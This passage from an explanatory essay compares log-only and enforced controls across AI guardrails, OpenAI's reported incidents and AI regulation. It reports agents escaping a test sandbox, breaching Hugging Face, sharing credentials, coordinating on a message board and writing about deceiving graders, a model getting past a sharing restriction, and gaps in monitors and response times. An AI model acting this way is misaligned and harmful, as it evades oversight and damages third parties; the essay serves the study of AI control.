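We also can't rerun a breach with the control enforced, and experts disagree about how capable some of these attackers were. A director at the security company McAfee called the program on Target's tills "absolutely unsophisticated and uninteresting", while an official at the Department of Homeland Security called it "incredibly sophisticated". An ordinary application control policy might have ended the attack if it was as simple as the director thought, but more sophisticated attackers would have had a better chance of getting round it. The HSE's attackers used fairly well-known tools and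 made little effort to hide, so blocking would have had a good chance of stopping at least some of what they did. But they had eight weeks and, by the end, administrators' passwords, which often let the holder turn a control off.

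## AI guardrails and agent restrictions that detect without blocking

Companies that build AI models into their products also have to choose between logging and blocking. Many use guardrails, which are programs that check a model's inputs and outputs. Most guardrails look only for listed kinds of harmful material, so they aren't default-deny. Agents are AI models that carry out tasks by running programs or opening web pages. Restrictions on agents are closer to default-deny because they often allow only approved tools and network addresses.

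Several vendors offer a monitoring mode for their guardrails. Few companies disclose how quickly their staff act on what this monitoring finds, but in 2026 OpenAI published several accounts, with dates, of its models breaking restrictions.

### Filters that label instead of blocking

Suppose an insurer runs a claims chatbot on Azure OpenAI, Microsoft's service for OpenAI's models. A customer describes her injuries from a car crash, and the content filter rates the message as medium-severity violence. The strictest setting blocks low-, medium- and high-severity content, and the loosest ordinary setting blocks only high-severity content. Microsoft's *Content filtering* also lists an "Annotate only" setting, which blocks nothing. With that setting, the model answers the customer, and the insurer's software receives a label with the category, the severity and whether the filter blocked the message.

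The insurer needs Microsoft's approval to use "Annotate only". Customers are also told to apply for approval in a reply on Microsoft's support forum that was still online in May 2026. Unlike most domain owners who use DMARC, the insurer starts under enforcement and has to ask to leave it, so it can't end up in monitoring mode because somebody forgot to finish a rollout.

In a narrower arrangement that needs no approval, the insurer can block only high-severity content and, according to Microsoft's *Content filtering annotations*, still receive labels for the levels it no longer blocks. The labels would show how many accident reports the stricter setting would have blocked. A website does much the same when it enforces a loose Content Security Policy while testing a strict one in report-only mode.

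Amazon's cloud division, AWS, sells access to AI models through its Bedrock service. AWS's *Options for handling harmful content detected by Amazon Bedrock Guardrails* lists three options for customers: block the content, mask it or only detect it. Masking works only for sensitive information and replaces details such as names and email addresses with tags. If the guardrail mistakes a street name for a person's name, the reader gets an odd sentence instead of a refusal, so a mistaken mask does less harm than a mistaken block.

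In detect mode, Bedrock takes no action and reports its findings in the trace, a diagnostic record that it returns with the response. *Amazon Bedrock Guardrails announces new capabilities to safely build generative AI applications* (2025), AWS's announcement of the mode in April 2025, presented detection as a way to preview a policy's results before deployment. An insurer whose software discards the trace loses those findings, as did the shop that forgot to give browsers a reporting address.

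Kong, which makes software that sits between a company's applications and the AI models they use, gives the clearest advice on leaving detection-only mode. Its *AI Azure Content Safety Policy* tells companies to run new rules in that mode, review the logs for false positives and then switch to enforcement, but it sets no deadline. The log omits the matched text unless the company turns on another setting, so a reviewer can see that a rule matched but can't easily tell whether the match was correct. Keeping the text means storing customers' messages, including accounts of their injuries, so a company may have a good reason to leave it out.

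Redpanda's *Agentic Data Plane*, the documentation for a platform on which companies run agents, calls the monitoring setting for guardrails "None". A guardrail with this setting still checks each message and records matches in the trace. Someone reading the configuration could easily think "None" means that no check takes place, or see a guardrail listed and assume that it blocks.

A newer AWS API for agents has no blocking mode. *Amazon Bedrock Guardrails announces a new API targeting agentic AI workflows* (2026) describes it as a way to run different checks at different steps of an agent's work. According to AWS's *Use the InvokeGuardrailChecks API in your application*, each check returns a score between 0 and 1, and the customer's own software determines the response. The insurer might let its agent read a web page whatever the score, but stop it from sending a payment if the score for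 a suspected attack is above 0.7.

This is flexible, but enforcement depends on code that one of the insurer's developers has to write. If the developer records the scores and plans to add the blocking later, the rollout can stall, and there is no setting an auditor could check to find out. The auditor would have to read the code or, like the Australian auditors with their calculator, try something the agent shouldn't be able to do.

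None of these vendors seems to have published how many customers use detection alone, or for how long. Outsiders can't look up a guardrail's setting as they can a DMARC record. Microsoft could presumably count its "Annotate only" customers fairly easily, since they have to apply for that setting.

### The case for logging first

The first version of a guardrail is usually crude. If the insurer's chatbot receives 10,000 messages a day and the filter rates 300 of them as violent, nearly all 300 may come from people describing accidents. Blocking from the start would turn those people away. A day in detect mode would reveal the problem but let through a few messages that really were abusive, which is probably worthwhile for a claims chatbot.

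Rules for agents are harder to write because harm can come from a series of actions that each look acceptable. An agent may need to read a customer list and send email, but it should not email the list to a stranger. A rule against all email would prevent this but also stop the agent from doing most of its job. The company can use records of whole tasks to write a better rule.

The argument is weaker for actions that can't be undone, so a company could reasonably log its agent's web searches for a month but require approval for payments from the first day.

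### Pausing a long-running model

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (20 July 2026) describes a model built to work alone for very long periods, which the company first let staff use on a limited, monitored basis. The model behaved in unwanted ways that OpenAI's tests had not revealed. In one exercise, it was told to share results only inside the company. It spent about an hour getting past a restriction at which earlier models had given up, then posted the results on a public website.

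OpenAI quickly closed the public post, but by then other people had seen the result and used it in their own work, so noticing the violation afterwards couldn't make the result private again. The restriction had been in enforcement mode.

OpenAI paused access and built a monitor that tracks the model's whole sequence of actions. If the monitor detects a possible attempt to bypass a limit, it can pause the session and alert the user, who can resume the work if they judge the alarm to be false. A mistaken pause disrupts work less than a mistaken block, so OpenAI could make the monitor more sensitive. However, the user wants the task finished, much as an administrator wants to avoid complaints, and so may be too quick to dismiss an alarm as false.

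OpenAI tested the new safeguards by recreating a few situations in which the model had misbehaved. The safeguards caught considerably more of the misconduct, and OpenAI judged everything they missed to be of low severity. It then restored limited access. When it published the post several weeks later, it had seen no serious circumvention and was adjusting the system to interrupt people less often. The company doesn't say how long the pause lasted or how many interruptions were false alarms.

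A good record in one setting is not a good guide to settings the monitor doesn't cover. On the day OpenAI published this account, its security staff were finding evidence that agents in a separate research environment had broken into another company.

### Warnings before the Hugging Face breach

That company was Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. In its August 2026 technical report, OpenAI traces the breach to ExploitGym, a test of whether a model can find and exploit security flaws. Agents ran in a sandbox, an isolated environment meant to keep them off the internet. They got out and, between 11 and 13 July, broke into parts of Hugging Face's systems while looking for material to help them solve the test.

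The breach was only partly a case of a control left in monitoring mode. The sandbox enforced its network restrictions and blocked at least one agent's attempt to reach the internet before the agent found another way. OpenAI had turned off the filters that its customers' versions of the models have, to measure what the models could do without them. The security monitoring behind the sandbox could only raise alerts, so once the sandbox failed, stopping the agents depended on a person deciding to do it.

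| Date in 2026 | What OpenAI's staff or tools noticed | Response |
|---|---|---|
| About 26 May | An agent exchanging messages with others and reaching the internet against the rules | None that OpenAI reports |
| 27 June | Agents scanning the research network | Staff investigated and advised that the run need not stop |
| 5 July | Failure of a shared service that agents had taken over | Staff took the service offline that day; cyber tests resumed on 7 July |
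| 19 July | Unusual activity involving internal accounts | Staff began stopping the runs after 5 hours and 34 minutes |

The first three warnings came before the breach, the earliest by more than six weeks. According to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), the report shows that the company missed some signs and failed to act on others. OpenAI concedes that, in hindsight, some early signals could have led it to respond sooner.

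On 19 July, agents kept gaining control of more parts of OpenAI's research systems while staff investigated. One agent solved its assigned exercise at 17:34 UTC, three minutes before responders began stopping the runs. By then, Hugging Face had detected the intrusion itself and disclosed it publicly.

OpenAI doesn't explain why staff let the run continue on 27 June. ExploitGym is an exercise in attacking computers, so the alert may have seemed normal once somebody had traced it there. Staff would have found the same scanning much harder to dismiss if it had come from an accounting program.

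Most of these details come from the company that had the failure. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) provides an outside check on what the agents did, based on a total of six days at OpenAI's premises.

### From alerts to automatic stops

After the breach, OpenAI changed how it handles unresolved alerts. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026), as of mid-August the company aimed to alert staff within 30 minutes of a concern surfacing. If staff couldn't establish within another 30 minutes that a serious alert was false, they were expected to pause the activity.

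Under this rule, the 27 June run should have stopped unless staff could show that the alert was wrong. The rule is somewhat like Microsoft's timed switch in that it defaults to enforcement when staff are unsure, but a person still has to act. OpenAI was also building a tool to end a test automatically if the staff on call didn't respond.

The company had meanwhile paused some training for two weeks. According to Help Net Security, the stricter security requirements caused significant research costs and delays, and monitoring increased the computing power needed to run the monitored models by about 20%.

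OpenAI also ran the recorded July activity through its expanded monitoring. Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training* reports that the system would have alerted security staff about 30 minutes after the agents escaped, more than 30 hours before they breached Hugging Face. OpenAI believes this would have left enough time to intervene. The replay shows that staff would have received an alert, but they had also received one on 27 June. The replay also tests the monitor on an incident its designers had already studied.

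In September, an OpenAI model in training reached the live internet. The monitor flagged it within 15 minutes, and a person began reviewing the alert three minutes later. The run was still going when the review began, so the monitor had again detected the violation without stopping it, although the response was much faster than in July. The Tribune's *OpenAI expands AI safety monitoring after agents breach restricted environments* reports that OpenAI then paused training of its most advanced models for 11 days, until 1 October.

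During that pause, on 29 September, OpenAI published guidelines for "safety cases", structured arguments that a training run is safe enough to proceed. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* lists measures from the guidelines, including a system that automatically pauses a run before it leads to harm and storage that prevents anyone from altering the agents' records later. The guidelines cover only reinforcement learning, the training stage in which a model tries tasks and earns a reward for success. OpenAI said it was still working towards safety cases.

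By November it had put part of this into practice. *Stopped in 35 secs* (Raj, 2026) describes a system called Control Room, which gives each research job an ID. Each time a job requests output from a model, the system running the model checks whether Control Room still authorises that ID. Jobs in which agents work with a model also need an approved safety case. If a monitor or a researcher withdraws the authorisation, the job stops receiving output within 35 seconds.

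Control Room runs in enforcement mode and denies requests by default. If it breaks down, it denies every request, whereas App Control can fall back to monitoring. OpenAI can choose the stricter behaviour more easily because a research job can usually wait until the next day, while a hospital often can't wait that long for a computer.

The 35 seconds begin only when a person or system triggers the stop. If staff took all the time the August rules allow, the agents could continue for about an hour after the monitor first flagged a concern. CIOL's *OpenAI Builds 35-Second Kill Switch for Risky AI Research* notes that OpenAI hasn't published how often it has stopped jobs with Control Room or how many of those stops were false alarms.

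If a company received 40 serious alerts a day and each took half an hour to check, checking them all would take 20 hours a day. Staff would probably start dismissing alerts quickly, and the rule to pause when in doubt would have little effect.

### What carries over from older controls

Incomplete records were also a problem for OpenAI, as they were for the websites and offices in the earlier sections. The company had monitored models' written reasoning before the breach, but it acknowledges that it had concentrated on staff using models for coding and paid less attention to research jobs, where the July agents were running. By late October, the monitoring covered every reinforcement learning run and test of models at least as capable as GPT-6 Astra, its flagship model, as well as all internal use of Codex, its coding agent.

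Responsibility was also unclear. An internal team had seen agents exchanging messages in May, and the staff who handled the June alert also knew about it. Yet when the shared service failed in July, the leaders of incident response did not know that the agents had a message board or why it mattered. OpenAI later planned to specify which teams must take part in a response and who may pause or end a run. The Irish health service had a similar gap.

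There is less evidence that fear of false blocks keeps these controls in monitoring mode. OpenAI's wish to interrupt its staff less often and its complaint about delays show that blocking disrupts work there. But no published account shows that anyone left an agent running to avoid that disruption.

### How agents differ from ordinary programs

If a guardrail detects violations without blocking them during reinforcement learning, the training can make the model more likely to break rules. When the model breaks a rule, succeeds at the task and earns a reward, the training reinforces similar behaviour. SELinux's permissive mode doesn't have this effect on the programs it monitors, because letting a web server read a forbidden file doesn't make it more likely to read another.

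OpenAI found signs of this when it searched its old records. In one run that helped produce the main model behind the breach, attempts to probe and exploit the surrounding systems became more common during training, and some had earned rewards. A developer who only logs violations during training may therefore be teaching the model to commit them. This is much harder to fix than wrong file labels on a permissive Linux server, because better rules won't undo what the model has learned, and the developer may have to retrain or discard it.

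Agents may also look for a way around a block. OpenAI's long-running model often did, whereas an ordinary program that SELinux denies access to a file typically reports an error or stops. In monitoring mode the first attempt succeeds, so the log can't show how the agent would have responded to a refusal. A company might see only harmless violations in its log, turn on enforcement, and then find its agent probing for gaps. It can learn how the agent reacts only by enforcing the rule somewhere, preferably on a few machines that hold nothing valuable.

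A log also goes out of date when the company replaces the model. In the insurer's case, six quiet months with one model would be little evidence of how its successor will behave, because the new model may be more persistent or have learned different shortcuts. Software updates cause a similar problem for application control, but there the administrator sees a new file that the policy doesn't recognise, whereas a new model can use the same approved tools for different purposes.

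The same model can behave very differently under different conditions. In a test OpenAI built after the breach, the models' tendency to attack surrounding systems could fall by a factor of more than 100 when they ran with the instructions and software that ChatGPT uses. Task difficulty mattered too. The 198 ExploitGym tasks that no model had ever solved made up 22% of the 898 tasks in total, but 93% of those that agents discussed on their message board. A trial with ordinary tasks and instructions could have recorded little suspicious activity.

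In *OpenAI shares some alignment problems*, the blogger thezvi objects to fixing problems as they appear, arguing that a developer who patches one failure after another is heading for a much worse one. OpenAI answers that tests built from real failures led to safer behaviour in later use. Both could be right, since the fixes may work for the current model while the next one fails in a new way. With an ordinary website, each correction to the policy at least stays useful until the site changes.

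### Speed

Agents can do damage faster than people can review it. On 11 July, agents got the first confidential data out of Hugging Face's systems at 04:38 UTC and had shared working credentials with one another by 05:04. OpenAI's later rules allow half an hour to decide whether an alert is false, which is longer than the 26 minutes between those events. An organisation that relies on people to read the log would have been too late to stop the agents from sharing credentials.

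According to NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Reveals How It Plans To Stop AI Agents*, an AI reviewer examines frontier training runs at the end of each turn (a stretch of the agent's work) and whenever the agent condenses its earlier notes. OpenAI was moving towards checks at least every 30 minutes, so a long turn could previously go unreviewed for longer.

But most of what went wrong in July had causes other than speed. Two weeks passed between the June alert and the first data leaving Hugging Face, enough time for a person to stop a test. The delay came from a decision to let the run continue and from people not sharing what they knew. A rule about who must stop a run and when would help more with both problems than faster monitoring would.

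### Models that recognise a test

An AI model might behave better because it is being evaluated, which is rare for an ordinary program. Apollo Research's *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (2025), a study with OpenAI of whether models secretly pursue their own goals, found that models' growing ability to recognise such tests made its results harder to interpret. OpenAI's publications list, *Research and releases*, includes a later study of how agents' behaviour differs between safety tests and real use.

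If a model recognises a trial and behaves more carefully because of it, the log will make enforcement look unnecessary. The July records were still informative, because the agents wrote openly in their reasoning about deceiving the automated graders and OpenAI found little evidence that they had tried to mislead human reviewers. Later models may not reveal their intentions as clearly.

A model's ability to recognise that it is being tested affects staged tests more than monitoring of real work. An insurer that runs its guardrail in detect mode on live claims observes the agent doing its actual job, so the model has no artificial setting to recognise. This is another reason to run a monitored trial, provided the agent can't yet make payments. For staged tests, OpenAI's September guidelines recommend tracking how often a model recognises that it is being tested and setting a limit above which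 the developer must not proceed.

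## AI laws and company commitments that take effect before they are enforced

OpenAI wrote its own restrictions on agents and can change them. Legislators in Europe and the United States have written other rules for AI companies. Some of these rules require companies to document or report what they do before anyone can penalise them for a violation.

That stage resembles a control in monitoring mode. How close the resemblance is depends on what goes on record, who can act on it, when enforcement begins and who can change that. The first row of this table describes a forgotten server, for comparison:

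| Rule | What goes on record | Who can act on it | When enforcement begins | Who can change that |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Server left in permissive mode | Denials in a log | Its administrator | No date | The same administrator |
| EU duties on general-purpose models | Documentation, training summaries, incident reports | The European Commission | 2 August 2026, a year after the duties | European Parliament and Council |
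| EU duties on high-risk systems | Nothing yet under these duties | National authorities, or the Commission for some systems | 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028 | European Parliament and Council, which have moved it once |
| Illinois audits | A yearly audit report | The state's Attorney General | 1 January 2028 | The state legislature |
| White House accord | Outside audits | Nobody with legal powers under the accord | No date | The signatories |
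| Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy 3.0 | Risk reports | Anthropic | When Anthropic judges that its own conditions are met | Anthropic |

### A year of duties without fines

The EU's AI Act treats general-purpose models, such as the ones behind ChatGPT, separately from the products built on them. Since 2 August 2025, providers of these models have had to keep technical documentation, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of their training content, according to Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026). The Commission could not fine them until 2 August 2026. *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026) puts the maximum fine at 3% of global turnover or €15 million, and adds that the Commission can also restrict access to a model.

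In the year between those dates, the Commission couldn't compel anyone to hand over records, because its formal powers to investigate providers began on the same day as its power to fine them. It therefore had less than a monitoring mode, and the closest equivalent among the older controls is a mail domain at p=none with no address for reports. The Commission's AI Office held informal talks with companies. *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* describes the office's approach in that period as very cooperative. Its author, Mätzler, is a lawyer whose firm represents providers of general-purpose AI (GPAI) models, so he saw this first-hand.

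The AI Office sent its first formal requests on 24 August 2026, according to Mätzler, although Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* gives the date as 29 August, a Saturday. One set of questions covered security, testing by outside experts and monitoring of models after release. According to Mondaq, the other set went to more than 30 companies that had neither published a detailed training summary nor taken part in the informal talks.

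A request isn't a finding that a company broke the law, and we can't calculate a rate from the 30 without knowing the total number of providers. Some may have released their first model only recently. Still, these companies had neither published the summary nor come to the talks, so an unenforced duty and a friendly regulator had not been enough to get them to do either.

There is still a good case for the grace year. Companies that wanted to comply had time to write their documentation, and the AI Office learned enough to know whom to question. The office then gained the power to fine on the date set in the law, and it began using its new powers within a month. The American order on DMARC and Microsoft's timed switch also had an easy first stage with an announced end.

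### What the Commission did next

On 6 November 2026 the Commission sent OpenAI and Anthropic further questions about agents that had escaped their test environments and entered other companies' systems. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technology, explained the questions to Portuguese journalists a few days later. According to Diário de Notícias' *Bruxelas quer mais explicações da OpenAI e da Anthropic*, she wanted to know how many incidents there had been, which of them happened in Europe, which models caused them and what the companies had changed since. She also said every company had answered the August questions and the office was analysing the replies.

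Companies have to report such incidents to the AI Office, and Virkkunen confirmed that OpenAI and Anthropic had done so. But ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026) reports that she conceded the Commission lacked a full picture and had learned of some cases from the press. That suggests the reporting system isn't working properly. She added that companies sometimes don't know what their own agents are doing.

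It isn't certain how far the Commission can go. *'AI must remain under human direction'* (Constantin, 2026) notes that lawyers contest the Act's reach, and cites an October Euronews report that the AI Office was investigating both companies. Three weeks later Virkkunen described an investigation as a possible step after the requests for information, so the Euronews report probably referred to those requests and not to a formal proceeding. By early December nobody had reported a fine against a model provider or an order to withdraw a model.

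Four months is a short time for a regulator, and the Commission may still be working through the answers. Some people doubt it will go further without pressure. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) summarises an open letter in which three civil society groups, two members of the European Parliament and several researchers asked EU leaders to follow the requests with evaluations, removal from the market and fines where needed. They also pointed out that the most demanding duties depend on what providers declare about themselves, and asked the EU to build the capacity to check claims about computing power and test results.

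That second request matters more for the comparison with monitoring mode. If the AI Office can't check a company's report, it may treat the report itself as compliance. The Australian audits showed that organisations can overstate their own compliance. The AI Office can evaluate a model itself if a provider's answers are insufficient, according to Mondaq, but it needs skilled staff to do so.

### The duties that moved

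The AI Act's rules for high-risk systems were due to apply from 2 August 2026 to systems such as software that screens job applicants or assesses creditworthiness, and a year later to AI in products such as medical devices and lifts. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, took effect on 27 July 2026, six days before the first date, and moved the dates to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028 respectively.

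The Omnibus gives two reasons for allowing companies more time: technical standards were late, and member states were late in setting up their authorities. Both are real obstacles. A company that sells recruitment software can't easily show that it meets an unfinished standard, and in a country without an authority, nobody would check. But companies caused neither delay, so giving them more time helps only if standards bodies and governments also use that time to finish their work.

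This postponement moved the duties as well as the penalties, so until December 2027 the recruitment company doesn't have to meet the requirements or report any failure to meet them. Regulators will get no log from these months, so the postponement is equivalent to SELinux's disabled mode rather than its permissive mode, which logs violations without blocking them.

The delay will continue to exempt some systems after it ends. A system already on the market before the relevant date comes under the rules only if its design changes significantly afterwards, and the Omnibus applies this to the type and model, not the individual copy. If the company sells the first copy of a new screening program in November 2027, it can still sell identical copies in 2030 without meeting the requirements. Under the original timetable, the rules would have covered that program from its first sale. The 16-month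 postponement therefore exempts new products released during that period, much as Google's SELinux requirement never applied to phones that didn't get the update. Companies revise software often, so many of these programs may soon lose the exemption. Those intended for public authorities have to comply by 2 August 2030 in any case.

The Commission had proposed a "stop-the-clock" mechanism that linked the start of the rules to readiness. According to A&O Shearman's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), the final compromise replaced it with fixed dates. Parliament and the Council in effect preferred these to a condition that someone would have to judge. Legal 500 advises companies not to plan on another extension. That is sensible, although the first date was also fixed and was still postponed. If the standards are late again in 2027, legislators will face the same argument for delay that they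 accepted in 2026.

Other parts of the Omnibus point towards stricter enforcement. It lets the AI Office inspect premises and impose daily penalties of up to 5% of a company's average daily income, mainly where the company builds a system on its own general-purpose model. It also banned AI systems that make sexual images of real people without their consent. The ban took effect on 2 December 2026, according to The Brussels Times' *EU bans non-consensual AI-generated nudes amid gender violence pushback* (2026), even though the Commission's guidelines on it were still a draft, open for comment until January. Unfinished guidance therefore doesn't always delay a rule. But a company can understand a ban on one kind of image without a technical standard much more easily than it can work out how accurate a credit-scoring system has to be.

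### After a bad audit in Illinois

Illinois passed its Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act in 2026. The Act takes effect on 1 January 2027, but its requirement for yearly independent audits starts a year later, according to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026). Rewind 93.5's *Illinois lawmakers pass landmark AI accountability bill* reports that legislators had already moved one of its dates from 2027 to 2028 while considering the bill.

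The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, a text of the bill from before the governor signed it, sets out the audit provisions in detail. They apply to developers with annual revenue above $500 million that train models using more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Each must publish a safety framework and follow it, and an auditor with no financial interest in the company checks whether it did.

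If the auditor finds that a developer released a model without a test that its framework requires, the report must describe and explain the deviation and include any recommendations. Within 30 days, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy of the report, which it must also send to the Attorney General and the state's emergency management agency. The audit provisions don't require the developer to withdraw the model, run the missing test or pass another audit before the next one is due.

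Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) explains that only the Attorney General can enforce the Act, with penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. The Attorney General would have a strong case in this example, because failing to follow the framework is itself a violation and the auditor has documented it. But for a developer with $500 million in annual revenue, $1 million is only 0.2% of that revenue. The European maximum of 3% would be $15 million.

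The developer also writes the framework. The bill lists the subjects the framework must cover but lets the developer set the thresholds, and change them if it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days. After a bad audit, the developer could therefore delete the test it failed and pass the next year, much as a website owner can stop violations of a content security policy by adding `unsafe-inline` to it. The public would still see the change and the developer's stated reasons.

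Some serious events might never be recorded. The bill gives a developer 72 hours to report a critical safety incident, but losing control of a model counts as one only if somebody is hurt or killed. The break-in at Hugging Face would probably have counted only if officials decided that the agents had deceived OpenAI in a way that materially raised the risk of a catastrophe.

### Promises that companies can rewrite

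On 29 September 2026 President Trump and six companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. It covers internal controls, an outside auditor and a committee of each company's board, as the Associated Press reported in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to ‘self-police’ AI development* (2026). The accord is voluntary, and no court can enforce it. A company that gets a bad audit can decide for itself how to respond.

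According to Infobae's *Directivos de Anthropic van a declarar en investigación sobre la seguridad* (2026), a presidential task force ordered AI companies to report safety incidents immediately. In October, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices deceptive and unfair business practices, sent OpenAI and Anthropic demands for information, each more than 50 pages long. It then required Anthropic executives to testify. The FTC asked for marketing material as well as incident records, so it might pursue a company for advertising commitments that the company then ignored, even though the accord carries no penalty. By early November, it had not brought a case against either company.

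Earlier versions of Anthropic's self-imposed Responsible Scaling Policy committed the company to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. Version 3.0, in effect since 24 February 2026, dropped that pledge and relies heavily on published safety roadmaps and risk reports. Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) that the company would no longer pause if it didn't have a significant lead over a competitor.

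The argument for this change is reasonable. If a careful company pauses alone, less careful companies will build the most advanced models, and the pause may make nobody safer. A pledge that the company would break under pressure is also worth little. But the condition for pausing used to depend on Anthropic's safeguards. It now depends on its rivals too, and might never be met in a close race. Anthropic also decides whether its lead is significant. Of these cases, this looks most like an administrator moving a control from enforcement back to monitoring, because the reports continue while the commitment to stop has weakened.

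Legislators can make such promises harder to abandon. The Illinois bill requires developers to follow their published frameworks, although they may still rewrite them. The Omnibus goes further for AI systems that the AI Office supervises. If a company under investigation offers a commitment, the office can make it legally binding and fine the company for breaking it. The company can't then get out of the commitment by publishing a new version.

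### Where the comparison fails

An administrator can extend a trial for years by doing nothing, and usually nobody else knows that a decision is due. The EU's legislators, by contrast, could postpone the high-risk rules only by passing a law in public. If Parliament and the Council had failed to agree by 2 August 2026, the first of those duties would have applied that day. Named officials are also responsible for enforcing a statute, and journalists can ask them what they have done, as four did in Lisbon. Officials may still not enforce the law, but forgetting is a much less likely reason for the delay.

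A company can prepare for enforcement before it begins, for example by hiring a compliance team a year ahead, whereas a web server in permissive mode keeps reading the wrong files until the policy is enforced. A grace period can therefore bring about compliance before anyone issues a fine. But companies can also lobby for a later date or an easier rule. Rewind 93.5 reports that amendments to the Illinois bill addressed concerns from Anthropic and others about matters such as auditors' qualifications and the protection of confidential information. Those changes may well have improved the bill, since the companies know their own systems best.

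SELinux enforces a policy by blocking the forbidden action, whereas the Commission and the Illinois Attorney General usually enforce a rule after someone has broken it, with a penalty meant to discourage further violations. The Commission's power to restrict access to a model is closer to blocking, but the Commission would first have to learn of the danger, and agents that escape during a test can do damage before the company releases the model.
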